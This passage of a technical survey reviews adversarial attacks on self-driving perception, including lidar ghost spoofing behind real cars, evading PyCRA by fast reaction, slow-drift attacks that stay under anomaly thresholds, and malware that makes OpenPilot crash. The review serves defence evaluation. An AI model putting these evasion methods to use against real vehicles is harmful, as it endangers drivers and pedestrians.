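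Placing the ghost behind a real car also evades CARLO. The real car blocks most of the laser light before it reaches the ghost, so little light appears to pass through the ghost. The ghost has few points, as would a real car in the same place.

The team simulated over 75 million attacks on recorded scenes, using seven perception systems, and ran a smaller sample against the defences. They had to rebuild CARLO and SVF because no source code was available. Their versions worked against the original attack at close range, so errors in the rebuilt code are unlikely to explain the results below.

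| Defence | Ghosts placed without regard to it | Frustum attack |
|---|---|---|
| **CARLO** | 5.5% succeeded on average | 92.3% to 100% of successful attacks still worked |
| **SVF** | 2.3% succeeded on average | 90.3% of successful attacks still worked |
| **Fusion of camera and lidar (three of four systems)** | Generally under 5% succeeded | Some attack worked for nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away |

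The two columns use different measures, so subtracting one from the other does not give the gap G. In the last row, "some attack worked" means at least one of the many combinations of distance and number of points succeeded against that car. An attacker on the road would have to choose the combination in advance. Even so, a wide range of combinations worked, and the average minimum number of points needed was generally below 20.

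Two other defences did little better. Shadow-Catcher, which looks for abnormal shadows behind objects, caught more of the attacks but also rejected 64 to 97 per cent of genuine objects when used with the fused systems. LIFE compares camera and lidar data. Hallyburton and colleagues argued from its design that it would fail, but did not run it. Its designers had reported that it misses false points behind or very near real objects.

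CARLO also had weaknesses that needed no frustum attack. Ghosts 30 metres away got past it about as often as they fooled an undefended detector. An attacker could hide a real car by scattering false points behind it. These points make it look as if laser light has passed through the car, so CARLO deletes the car as a ghost. With up to 200 random points, this worked more than 40 per cent of the time on cars 50 metres away. The undefended detector does not have this weakness, so a tester should always look for harm that the defence itself makes possible.

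### What the first adaptive attacks missed

Yulong Cao and Z. Morley Mao worked on both papers, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for why the first adaptive attacks failed. In those attacks, the researchers kept the original goal of creating a ghost on open road 5 to 8 metres ahead and looked for a better arrangement of points there, where a sparse cluster is least plausible. Even a thorough search over arrangements would not have found the frustum attack, because it depends on a different position.

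A tester could have found this weakness in CARLO by first writing down what the defence assumes about an attack, as in the method used for patch filters. CARLO assumes that laser light will pass through a ghost, so the tester would then look for places where something blocks the light before it reaches the ghost. Designers tend to test a defence against the attack that prompted it, so their assumptions about that attack carry over into the test.

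Sun, Cao and colleagues claimed only to defend against ghosts directly ahead at close range, though, and Hallyburton and colleagues confirmed that CARLO and SVF greatly reduce those. A ghost behind a real car is also less immediately dangerous, because the victim already has a reason not to drive into that space.

Hallyburton and colleagues therefore tested attacks over several frames. In a simulated junction, they placed ten clusters over two seconds behind a car 35 metres away, each closer to the victim than the last. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision about one second later. In a simulated motorway scene, five frames of false points made the car ahead seem to be pulling away, which could lead the victim to speed up towards it.

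In a third test, the researchers used Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. They recorded a simulated drive, added a ghost to the data, ran Apollo on the result and replayed its commands. Apollo braked to a stop. But this ghost was in front of the real car, while the ghosts used to test CARLO were all 5 to 16 metres behind one. CARLO might well have caught the ghost in the Apollo test, because the light that reached the real car would have had to pass through it. To find out, someone would have to run CARLO inside the driving software and search for the ghost that does the most harm to the whole system.

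### Switching the sensor off to expose an attacker

Unlike CARLO, which examines measurements after the sensor has made them, PyCRA (2015) tests the sensor while it is working. It switches off the sensor's own signal at random moments, during which the sensor should receive nothing. If the receiver still picks up a signal, someone else must be sending it. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016), an extended account of PyCRA, reports that the method accurately detected attacks on a magnetic encoder, a sensor that measures rotation.

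An attacker who doesn't know about PyCRA keeps transmitting when the sensor's signal stops, and is detected. An informed attacker can listen for that signal and stop whenever it stops, so whether PyCRA detects the attack depends on how quickly the attacker can react.

A simplified model shows how. Let d be the time from the moment the sensor goes quiet until the attacker's signal also disappears from the receiver. Let e be the time that genuine echoes take to fade, during which the sensor can't draw any conclusion from what it receives. Let T be the interval between the sensor's samples. After the echoes have faded, the next sample may be up to T away, so PyCRA is certain to catch the attacker in a single test only if

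d > e + T.

If d is less than e, the attacker always escapes detection. If d is between e and e + T, the chance of catching the attacker in one test is (d − e)/T, provided the sensor can switch off at any moment between two samples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensor samples every 100 microseconds, echoes fade in 5, and the attacker reacts in 20. A test succeeds only if a sample falls between 5 and 20 microseconds after the sensor switches off its signal. Each test then has a 15 per cent chance of success, and 20 independent tests have a 96 per cent chance of catching the attacker at least once. But many digital sensors would switch off their signal in step with their sampling. The first sample after the switch would then always come 100 microseconds later, after the attacker had stopped, so repeating the test would not help.

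The attack in *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) exploits this weakness. The paper points out that PyCRA's only secret is when the sensor's signal changes, and that the sensor reveals each change to anyone listening as soon as it happens. An attacker who samples the signal much faster than the sensor does can notice the change and stop transmitting before the sensor takes its next sample. Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust and general defence against spoofing of active sensors yet existed.

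The extended version of PyCRA includes a "confusion phase" meant to make each switch-off harder to notice and so lengthen d. This helps against a given attacker, but the defence still needs a lower limit on d, which depends partly on the attacker's equipment. Any security claim for PyCRA should therefore state the fastest attacker it covers. Stating only whether the attacker knows about PyCRA is not enough, because PyCRA still catches an informed attacker with slow equipment.

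The problem is worse for sensors that measure distant objects. A magnetic encoder measures a part that is always close by, so echoes are hardly an issue. A lidar with a range of 150 metres has to wait a microsecond for the last genuine echo. Light takes a tenth of a microsecond to reach an attacker 15 metres away and return, which leaves the attacker nine-tenths of a microsecond to react. *Sampling Race* addresses such sensors, including radar and sonar, where the distance to the object is not known in advance.

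### Random timing and coded pulses

Some newer lidars randomise the interval between pulses. Some use pulse fingerprinting, in which they give each pulse a recognisable form, such as two flashes with a particular gap, and reject echoes that lack it.

Random pulse timing should work best against ghosts that are closer than the attacker, because the attacker has to predict the next pulse to create them. If the timing varies over a range of 20 nanoseconds, the attacker's points will scatter over 3 metres. How much variation is enough depends on the detector. Hallyburton and colleagues used random clusters with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in distance, and these fooled detectors about as well as the outline of a car did, so a designer can't assume that a ghost is harmless because its points no longer form the shape of an object.

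An attacker who answers each pulse after detecting it doesn't need to predict anything, but can fake points only at their own distance or beyond, and only in directions from which they can pick up the pulses. That may be enough for some frustum attacks, in which the ghost appears behind a real car. In Hallyburton and colleagues' physical experiment, the laser was also behind the target car.

Pulse fingerprinting blocks an attacker who sends plain pulses. But an attacker who can copy the form of each pulse as it arrives could send back a convincing echo, though it would appear no closer than the attacker's own position. If the form never changes, the attacker can learn it once and reuse it, so a fixed fingerprint is much weaker than one that varies at random.

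Neither technique recovers a genuine echo that the attacker has drowned out. A lidar may reject every false pulse and still miss a pedestrian because its receiver was overwhelmed when the real echo arrived. False signals can also enter through electromagnetic interference, which Khan and colleagues list among the ways to inject false points into a lidar or blind it. Interference that acts on the circuits does not have to imitate a pulse of light.

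Many studies treat blinding as a lesser problem. *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2023) excludes jamming from its survey because it gives the attacker less control and is usually easy to detect. That is reasonable in a study of how attackers make a vehicle do what they choose. But a car that detects jamming still has to respond without its lidar, and an attacker who only wants the car to stop may succeed.

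A manufacturer who claims that a lidar "resists spoofing" should report separate results for ghosts nearer than the attacker, ghosts further away, and the removal of real objects. Random timing could do very well against the nearer ghosts and poorly against removal. Tests of any randomised defence should withhold only the random values from the attacker, and should include crude attacks that don't try to guess them.

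### Is fusion a defence?

The results in the table suggest that a second sensor helps. Three of the four fused systems resisted most ghosts that appeared only to the lidar, without a special defence. The fourth, EPNet, was still vulnerable, probably because nearly 40 per cent of the objects it reported were false even without an attack. Fusion can therefore protect against an attacker who has not considered the camera, if the system uses the disagreement between the sensors.

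The frustum attack then defeated the same systems while still injecting signals only into the lidar. The attacker did not need to falsify the camera image because it already showed a real car in the right direction. At least for these systems, an attacker can therefore defeat fusion without reaching every sensor.

The simulation by Khan and colleagues, mentioned earlier as a challenge to fault analysis, models an attacker who would falsify both sensors by projecting an infrared pattern into the camera and injecting matching points into the lidar. The attacker would not know the model's weights, but would know roughly how the sensors are positioned relative to each other. In the scene presented in the paper, the system reported a false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74 and a real car with only 0.43, which the researchers attributed to the car's greater distance.

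This was a simulation, with no infrared light or lasers. The researchers used a photograph of a real pedestrian and gave the false lidar points a real pedestrian's density and spread, so they tested how fusion responds to two almost perfect false signals. In a real attack, the projected pattern would probably be blurred or incomplete, and the lidar points would be subject to the limits on timing and angle. A late signal would also appear in the wrong place, because a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 1.4 metres in 50 milliseconds.

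It is also unclear how much the camera contributed. The paper calls its detector a PointPillars fusion model, but Hallyburton and colleagues, and Sun, Cao and colleagues, class PointPillars as lidar-only. Running the same scene with only the false picture, and again with only the false points, would show whether the system needed both. A success rate over many scenes would be more informative than a single example.

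The simulation supports the modest conclusion that checking whether sensors agree can't expose an attacker who makes them agree. How hard that is on a real road is unknown, and the frustum attack suggests that an attacker may not need to do it. Tests of fusion as a defence should therefore include at least three attackers: one who falsifies a single sensor and ignores the others, one who falsifies a single sensor so that it is consistent with the others' readings, and one who falsifies several sensors together. Most of the reassuring results for fusion come from tests against the first kind of attacker.

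## Testing against an attacker who reacts while the system runs

Hallyburton and colleagues made Apollo brake for a ghost by adding it to a recorded drive. The sensor data therefore kept coming from a car that wasn't braking, even after Apollo braked. This test is enough to show that a prepared ghost can stop the car, but it can't show what an attacker would do after seeing the car slow down or drive on.

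### Why a recording leaves the attacker out

A drive with a reacting attacker is a loop with four steps:

image: oₜ = C(sₜ, aₜ)

command: uₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ)

next situation: sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, uₜ)

next attack: aₜ₊₁ = α(v₁, …, vₜ)

Here sₜ is the positions and speeds of the car and everything around it, aₜ is what the attacker does, and vₜ is what the attacker can see. C stands for the camera, π for the driving software including its defence, F for the physics of the road, and α for the attacker's strategy.

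A recording fixes every sₜ beforehand, which removes the third step. The car's commands no longer affect its motion, so nothing the attacker sees depends on how the defence responded. The fourth step then becomes a fixed schedule that the attacker could have written before the test.

Testing on recorded frames can overstate or understate the harm a patch does. A patch that fools the detector in most recorded frames may have no effect on the road, because the car corrects itself between errors. It may also do more harm than in the recorded test if the first wrong turn brings the car closer to the patch. Filming a real patch from a moving camera doesn't solve this problem if the researchers run the detector on the video afterwards.

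A closed-loop test, run in a simulator or on a track, lets the vehicle's responses affect what happens next. Only a quarter of the attacks and defences in Shen and colleagues' survey were tested this way. The attacker can be a program that chooses each move using only the information the threat model allows, received after a realistic delay. The tester counts the drives that end in harm rather than the frames in which the detector is wrong.

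### An error that grows too slowly to notice

Many consistency checks compare each measurement with the recent past, and an attacker who can act over many frames can change what the recent past looks like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead 10 times a second. Its tracker predicts each measurement, and rₜ is the difference between the prediction and what the sensor reports. Small differences are normal, so the check ignores a small allowance k in every frame and adds up the rest:

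Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + |rₜ| − k), with an alarm when Sₜ ≥ h.

S starts at zero, the allowance k is 0.02 metres per frame, and the threshold h is 0.5 metres. For simplicity, the true distance stays constant, the sensor has no noise, and the tracker predicts that each measurement will equal the last one.

| Attack | Sum S | Time to reach a 1 m error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sudden error of 1 m** | 0.98 in the first frame | At once | At once |
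| **Growth of 0.03 m a frame** | Rises by 0.01 a frame | 3.4 seconds | After 5 seconds, at 1.5 m |
| **Growth of 0.02 m a frame** | Stays at 0 | 5 seconds | Never |
| **Jump of 0.5 m, then 0.02 m a frame** | Stays at 0.48 | 2.6 seconds | Never |

In the third row, the error builds up step by step because the tracker bases each prediction on the previous false measurement. The check therefore measures only the latest 2 centimetres of error. A tester who tried only sudden errors would report that the check catches every error.

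If no alarm is raised, the error after n frames is less than nk + h. The error in the last row of the table comes close to this limit, but an attacker must know k and h to achieve that. The limit also depends on the simple tracker. A tracker that also estimates speed predicts that a steady drift will continue, so the attacker can add another 2 centimetres to the step in every frame. The error then passes 1 metre in the tenth frame, after one second. The false motion matches a vehicle ahead accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, which is unremarkable in traffic.

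Reducing the allowance slows the attacker down but makes ordinary noise more likely to trigger false alarms. Comparing the measurement with a reference the attacker can't shift is more effective. If an untouched radar measures the same distance, the difference between the two readings is the whole accumulated error instead of the latest step. With the same settings, the slow drift in the third row would trigger the alarm in the eighth frame, at an error of 16 centimetres. Real sensors never agree to within 2 centimetres, so the allowance would have to be larger. If it were 30 centimetres, an attacker could keep up an error of that size indefinitely, but any larger error would trigger the alarm if it lasted long enough.

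An absolute reference, such as a surveyed map or the known width of a lane, works in the same way, because false measurements don't change it. How long the attacker can reach the sensor also matters. With the simple tracker, an attacker who has only two seconds can't hide an error of 0.9 metres or more. In the drone tests by Dash and colleagues, the gradual attack ran for 15 seconds before the alarm went off.

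### A slow attack on cruise control

In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that resembles the slow drift. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car behind slower traffic. OpenPilot's version uses a deep neural network (DNN) to estimate the distance to the car ahead. The attack alters the camera's images before they reach the network, so that the network overestimates this distance and the cruise control speeds up to close the gap.

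The attacker has inside access, in these experiments through malware in a software update. The malicious code waits until the victim is within about two or three seconds of the car ahead and gaining on it. It then pushes the trend of the estimated distance upwards, since a sudden jump might trigger an anomaly detector. It also keeps its changes to the image within the noise that the car's Kalman filter, a standard method of combining predictions with noisy measurements, allows for. A new image arrives every 50 milliseconds, which is too soon to search for a pattern from scratch, so the code reuses the one from the previous image, moves and resizes it to follow the car ahead, and improves it.

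The researchers ran OpenPilot in a closed loop with the driving simulator CARLA. In each of 1,000 drives per attack, the victim car approached a slower car at 60 miles an hour. They then repeated the drives with limits on acceleration, a simulated driver who brakes 2.5 seconds after noticing something wrong, and, in some runs, automatic emergency braking. The table gives the share of drives that ended in a collision.

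| Changes to the image | No safety features | Emergency braking off, or using the same falsified images | Emergency braking with its own camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| **Auto-PGD** | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| **The new attack** | 100% | 82.6% | 48.7% |

Auto-PGD had time for only five steps per image, and its changes were visible enough to alert the simulated driver in every drive. A tester who relied on it would therefore have concluded that the safety features prevent every collision.

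Emergency braking with its own camera is an example of the independent sensor from the previous section. It came on in every drive, but in nearly half of them the drift delayed it until too late. So when a system relies on an independent sensor, the tester needs to check that the sensor's alarm leaves enough time to stop.

Malware with this much access could also control the accelerator directly, but this worked less well than the image attack. With emergency braking on, an attack that sent false acceleration commands succeeded in 20.3 per cent of drives. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the exact commands that the image attack had produced, the success rate was 34.5 per cent. Falsifying the images does more harm because it can mislead the emergency brake as well as the cruise control.

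The attack's success depended heavily on timing. When the researchers started the same attack at random moments, with no safety features, it succeeded in only 3.5 per cent of drives. But the random attacks lasted at most 2.5 seconds, so their shorter duration may explain some of the difference. The 82.6 per cent success rate also depends on how observant the simulated driver is. By default, the driver notices when the altered part of the image, as shown on the device's screen, changes by more than 15 per cent on average. With that threshold lowered to 1 per cent, the success rate fell to 20.4 per cent, and at 0.5 per cent it fell to zero.

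The team also used a real car, a 2020 Lexus with OpenPilot installed. On the road, one copy of the network drove on clean images while a second copy received altered ones, and the second overestimated the distance by 15.3 metres on average. This measured the error safely in traffic, but the test was open-loop because the false distances never reached the controls. For the closed-loop test, the researchers built a mock car from plastic pipe with a photograph of a car's rear on the back. Without the attack, the Lexus followed it at a safe distance. With the attack, the Lexus hit it even though emergency braking came on. The warning sounded 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, less than the 2.5 seconds the researchers allow for a driver to react.

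### When the rest of the car overrules the model

The other parts of a driving system can also cancel an attack. In November 2025, *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* tested patches in CARLA against three complete driving programs, or agents: TCP, NEAT and Rails. All three were entries in a public competition and ran with their code unchanged. The patches were fixed, and the attacker knew only the agent's vision model.

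Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three agents. The researchers had to adjust the patch for the simulator's lighting. An unadjusted patch had no effect on TCP, and neither did a patch of random noise. The researchers also switched off the simulator's lighting on the patch, which made the attack easier than it would be outdoors.

Patches designed to steer the car out of its lane, or make it miss a turn, fooled the models of TCP and NEAT but at first failed to change the car's course. On a straight road, for example, TCP's model predicted a path to the left, but the car kept going straight. Both agents have a rule that compares the predicted path with the next GPS point on the route. If the directions differ too much, the agent discards the predicted path and steers towards the GPS point. When the researchers disabled this rule in TCP, the patches succeeded. They calculated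 that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town.

NEAT still made its turn with the rule disabled, probably because of its PID controller, which calculates the steering from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The patch had only weakened the predicted turn, and the controller seems to have compensated. When the researchers replaced the model's prediction with a constant wrong direction, the controller did not correct it.

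A test of the vision models alone would have counted these steering patches as successes. If the attacker is passive, the closed-loop result is more accurate and more reassuring, but we can't infer much from it about an attacker who knows the rule. As a check, the researchers forced the predicted direction to a constant left turn, and with the rule in place the car stayed in its lane. But that is a very large error, the kind the rule catches. A predicted direction just inside the rule's limit would leave the model in control. As with the slow drift, the most harmful error may be a moderate one, and finding it would take a search that includes the rule.

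An attacker could also choose a different goal, such as making the car brake when it shouldn't. The GPS rule wouldn't help then, because it corrects the direction of travel. The attacker in this study also put up only one patch and didn't react to the result. The attacker described by Sun and colleagues, with a screen on the car in front, would have noticed that the victim had not turned and tried another patch.

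### Patterns that change with the view

Researchers first used screens because a printed patch tends to work from only some angles. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues attached flat screens to the back and side of a parked car and filmed it from four metres away. They wanted the detector YOLOv2 to miss the car or label it as something else. They computed a separate pattern for each range of viewing angles and switched between patterns by hand as the camera moved round. In a real attack, the car would need some way to locate the camera.

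The paper's headline success rate, 90 per cent of video frames, comes from the side view, where a single unchanging pattern did best and switching between patterns reduced the rate to 12 per cent. From the back, the rate was 74 per cent with one pattern, 81 per cent with two and 52 per cent with four. These are the best results from three ways of computing the patterns, and with one of the three, switching lowered the rate for the back view. Over a full quarter-circle, the best combination hid the car in 80 per cent of frames, or 72 per cent if the attack also had to prevent the labels "bus" and "truck".

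In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) put a seven-inch screen on a small moving robot car. They wanted a second robot car to mistake a nearby traffic sign for a stop sign, so that the first could cross a junction ahead of it. The screen showed one of three patterns, computed for near, middle and far distances. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector reported a stop sign.

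| Real sign | Changing pattern on a screen | Fixed pattern on a screen | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go straight** | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% |
| **Turn** | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% |
| **Pedestrian crossing** | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% |

Switching added between 3 and 10 percentage points, much less than the difference between a screen and a print. The screen had a success rate of zero until the researchers trained a network to imitate how its colours look through the victim's camera. The percentages are also shares of frames, so they don't measure how often the second car gave way.

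In both studies, the attacker responds to the camera's position but not to whether the attack is working. This is a mild form of online attack, and switching produced modest gains. A tester can't assume that an attacker who also watches the result would gain as little.

### A patch that waits for one car

An ordinary patch affects every vulnerable car that passes, so a manufacturer could send out a survey car to find it. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a patch that does nothing until the attacker aims sound at a particular car's camera. Many cameras use motion sensors to steady the picture, and the right sound makes these sensors register movement that isn't happening. The camera compensates for the false movement, which blurs the image, and the blur activates the patch.

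The search for such a pattern has two goals, and in simplified form it minimises

E[ L₊ + λL₋ ],

where L₊ is low when the blurred patch fools the detector, L₋ is low when the detector works normally without the blur, and λ sets the balance between them. As before, E is an average over images and viewing conditions.

The researchers tested printed patches on a small self-driving vehicle that used a smartphone as its camera. Some patches hid a real stop sign, and others made the detector report one that wasn't there. When the attacker knew the detector, the success rate was 100 per cent for hiding a sign and 86.4 per cent for creating one. Blur without a patch hid the sign in only 3.3 per cent of frames, and normal driving rarely triggered a patch.

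Each of these rates comes from the best run of 150 consecutive frames, about five seconds, in a video of around 300. The main tests took place at 5 kilometres an hour, and no test went above 15. From the roadside, the sound worked up to about 6 metres away. A car doing 50 kilometres an hour would pass through that range in less than a second. An attacker who follows the victim, or hides a device in the car, would have more time.

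Zhu and colleagues ran the detectors on the recorded video and left a closed-loop test for future work. So it isn't known whether a car would brake for the false sign, or whether a tracker would keep tracking a real sign it had detected before the sound began.

The main lesson for testers is that a defence can appear to work because the attack was switched off. A patch filter that ignores an untriggered TPatch has not been shown to stop the attack. The blur that triggers the patch may be easier to spot than the patch itself, and the paper suggests comparing each image's quality with the previous one's and giving less weight to detections in poor images. An attacker who knew about this defence would then look for the mildest blur that still triggers the patch.

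### Defences that take another look

A robot that isn't sure what it is looking at can move its camera and look again. Embodied Active Defense (EAD) does this with two networks. One combines each new view with a running summary of the earlier ones, and the other chooses where the camera goes next. EAD chooses each move for its immediate benefit. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces REIN-EAD, a version that learns to plan over a longer series of views.

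In one set of tests, an attacker used a patterned patch to make a face recognition system mistake them for someone else. When the camera moved at random, the strongest attack still succeeded 77 per cent of the time. Combining the views reduced this to 31 per cent, and EAD's learned movements reduced it to 11 per cent.

Testing this against an informed attacker is difficult because the pattern affects where the camera goes, and the camera's path determines which pattern works best. Computing gradients through a whole series of views also takes a lot of memory. The researchers' first adaptive attack therefore replaced the learned movements with random ones and looked for a pattern that worked on average. They also used a memory-saving technique to attack the whole system with true gradients, and attacked the two networks separately. These tests are more thorough than those of most patch defences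 described earlier. The table gives attack success rates against REIN-EAD.

| Task | Best non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack with random movements | Worst adaptive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passing as someone else** | 7.37% | 4.21% | 7.37% |
| **Avoiding recognition** | 13.54% | 8.16% | 14.43% |
| **Misclassifying a 3D object** | 4.34% | 28.96% | None listed |

In the two face recognition tasks, the first adaptive attack did less damage than an attack that ignored the defence, which suggests a weak search, as with thermometer encoding. The most damaging adaptive result only matched the non-adaptive attack in one task and exceeded it by less than a point in the other. The non-adaptive attack already looked for patterns that work from a range of angles, so there may have been little left to gain, but these figures can't rule out a better attack.

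On 3D objects, the adaptive attack succeeded against REIN-EAD 28.96 per cent of the time, nearly seven times as often as the best non-adaptive attack. REIN-EAD still did better than the other defences in the comparison, the best of which let through 45.08 per cent of attacks. The 28.96 per cent rate is the better measure of REIN-EAD's robustness on 3D objects, though stronger adaptive attacks might raise it.

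All these attackers had to commit to one pattern before the camera moved. If L is the error after a series of views, they were looking for

the maximum over p of E[ L(view 1 with p, view 2 with p, …) ].

An attacker with a screen could look for

the maximum over p₁, p₂, … of E[ L(view 1 with p₁, view 2 with p₂, …) ],

which can't be lower, because showing the same pattern every time is one of the options. The defence benefits from the difficulty of finding one pattern that works from everywhere, and screens like those of Hoory and colleagues remove much of that difficulty. On the other hand, a defence that remembers earlier views might notice that the pattern has changed while the object has not. Putting such a screen in front of a camera that can move would show which effect is stronger.

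A car is also less able to view an object from different angles than a robot that can walk round it. At 50 kilometres an hour and 10 frames a second, a car travels 22 metres while collecting 16 views, nearly all looking straight ahead.

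## What a guarantee covers against an active adversary

A search for attacks can find a damaging one, but it can't rule out a worse one that nobody has tried. Two kinds of guarantee go further. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated set can change the system's output on a given input, so knowing the defence doesn't help an attacker who stays within that set. A statistical guarantee covers average performance, for example that the system will be right on at least 90 per cent of inputs. It assumes that the inputs resemble the data used to set it up, and an attacker who chooses the inputs can make that assumption false.

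Certificates give an upper bound on W, the harm done by the worst permitted attack. If a defence has certificates for 62 of 100 test images, a permitted attack can cause errors on at most the other 38.

### The double-masking proof

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) protects an image classifier against one square patch. The attacker can put the patch anywhere, fill it with any pixels, and know everything about the classifier and the defence. The defender needs to know only the patch's maximum size.

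The defence covers parts of the image with blank masks and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. At least one mask must hide the whole patch, wherever the patch is. If the patch is p pixels wide and each mask starts s pixels after the previous one, the masks must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

In a simple example, the image is a single row of nine pixels showing a pedestrian, and the patch is up to two pixels wide. With s = 2, the masks are three pixels wide and four are enough. Before any attack, the tester tries every pair of masks on the clean image, including each mask paired with itself, for a total of ten combinations. If the classifier outputs "pedestrian" all ten times, the image has a certificate.

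Now an attacker who wants the answer "sign" puts a patch on pixels 4 and 5. The defence tries one mask at a time.

| Mask | Pixels it hides | Visible part of the patch | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1–3 | All of it | "Sign", if the attack works |
| **B** | 3–5 | None | "Pedestrian" |
| **C** | 5–7 | Pixel 4 | "Sign", if the attack works |
| **D** | 7–9 | All of it | "Sign", if the attack works |

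The attacker can't change the answer under mask B. Mask B hides the patch, so the masked image is identical to the masked clean image, which the tester has already checked.

When the answers disagree, the defence checks each minority answer by adding a second mask. Here it keeps mask B, which gave the minority answer "pedestrian", and adds A, B, C and D in turn. B still hides the patch, so all four answers are "pedestrian". Because they agree, the defence returns "pedestrian", even though three of the four first-round answers were "sign".

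The attacker could instead try to make "sign" a minority answer that survives the second round. Suppose only mask A gives "sign". The defence keeps A and adds each of the other masks in turn. Adding B hides the patch, so that answer is "pedestrian". The second-round answers are not unanimous, so the defence rejects "sign". No minority answer is left, and it returns the majority answer, "pedestrian".

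The general proof follows the same steps. A wrong label can't be unanimous in the first round, because the prediction is correct under the mask that hides the patch. It can't pass the second round as a minority label, because one of the second masks hides the patch and makes the prediction correct. It can't be returned by default as the majority label, because the right label would then be in the minority and would already have passed the second round.

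For any patch within the assumed size, the guarantee holds whatever the patch looks like, so it also covers adaptive attacks. A patch on pixels 4 to 6 is one pixel too wide, and no mask hides all of it. The attacker might then make the classifier output "sign" under all four masks, and the defence would return that label immediately.

### Clean and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the defended system labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and can also certify. The table gives both for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The images are 224 pixels square, so a patch 32 pixels square covers about 2 per cent of an image and one 16 pixels square about 0.5 per cent.

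| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 0.5% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best method before PatchCleanser (historical)** | 54.6% | 26.0% | – |
| **PatchCleanser, 2021 (historical)** | 83.9% | 62.1% | – |
| **PatchCURE, as tested in 2026** | 81.4–81.6% | 53.4% | 63.5% |
| **VOT, as tested in 2026** | 71.4% | 41.2% | 50.9% |
| **MRCert, 2026** | 81.3% | 39.5% | 57.8% |

The last three rows come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). VOT, a method from 2024, uses smoothing, which lowers its clean accuracy by about 10 points. The 2021 result is still the highest for the larger patch, but the 2026 tests used a different underlying network, so the table doesn't show that certificates have got worse.

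Much of the later work addresses other problems. *PatchCURE* (2023) is meant to make certified defences faster as well as stronger. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double-masking to images with several correct labels, and *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) covers systems that return the k most likely labels instead of one.

PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image at its most accurate setting, and a car doing 50 kilometres an hour travels about 9 metres in that time. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2 to 44.3 per cent. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the defence on only some of the frames in a video, or spreading the work over several processors.

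A more basic difficulty is that the PatchCleanser certificate applies to clean test images with known labels. A car on the road has no label to check against, and the image may already contain a patch. Comparing all the masked answers with the classifier's answer on the full image requires no label, but this check fails whenever a patch has fooled the classifier on an image that had a certificate, because the mask that hides the patch restores the right label. The image then loses its certificate even if the defence goes on to recover the right label.

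MRCert avoids this by using up to four masks at once and applying different checks to images that appear clean or patched. The researchers attacked 500 ImageNet images and looked at those where the patch had fooled the undefended classifier. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1 per cent of these with the smaller patch and 24.8 per cent with the larger. PatchCURE certified none, but it labelled more of the patched images correctly (62.2 per cent compared with 49.0 per cent for the larger patch), so a buyer may have to choose between higher accuracy and knowing which labels to trust.

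Even a certificate issued on the road shows only that a patch hasn't changed the label. If the classifier would have mistaken a pedestrian for a sign without a patch, that wrong label can still receive a certificate.

### What DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker certify

An object detector returns a list of boxes, so there is no single label to certify. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, prove the weaker guarantee that the system will either detect part of a certified object or raise an alert. The proof covers attacks that use one patch to hide an object.

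DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a second model that estimates where objects of any kind are. Each feature in the second model depends on an area of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only a limited number of them. The model also sets negative evidence to zero, so at worst a patch can cancel the evidence from the features it reaches. If enough evidence remains for every permitted patch position, DetectorGuard certifies the object. In use, the system raises an alert when it finds strong evidence of an object where the ordinary detector has drawn no box.

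These are the 2021 results for the YOLOv4 detector with a patch covering about 0.6 per cent of the image. The last three columns give the share of objects with a certificate, which is a different measure from AP.

| Dataset | Clean AP, undefended | Clean AP, defended | Certified, patch far away | Certified, patch close | Certified, patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **KITTI (driving)** | 93.1% | 92.4% | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
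| **PASCAL VOC** | 92.9% | 92.4% | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| **MS COCO** | 73.6% | 73.4% | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |

The defence reduces performance on clean images by almost nothing, but it certifies few objects. The last column applies to a patch on a pedestrian's shirt, and it shows that about one object in 50 is certified on the driving images. Many objects in these datasets are small, and in MS COCO more than 44 per cent are smaller than the patch. The detector may still find an uncertified object during an attack, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

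An attacker who wants the car to stop could also try to trigger an alert, which would count as a success for the defence under the guarantee. DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 1.7 per cent of clean KITTI images. If that rate held for video at 10 frames a second, the system would raise a false alert about every six seconds on average.

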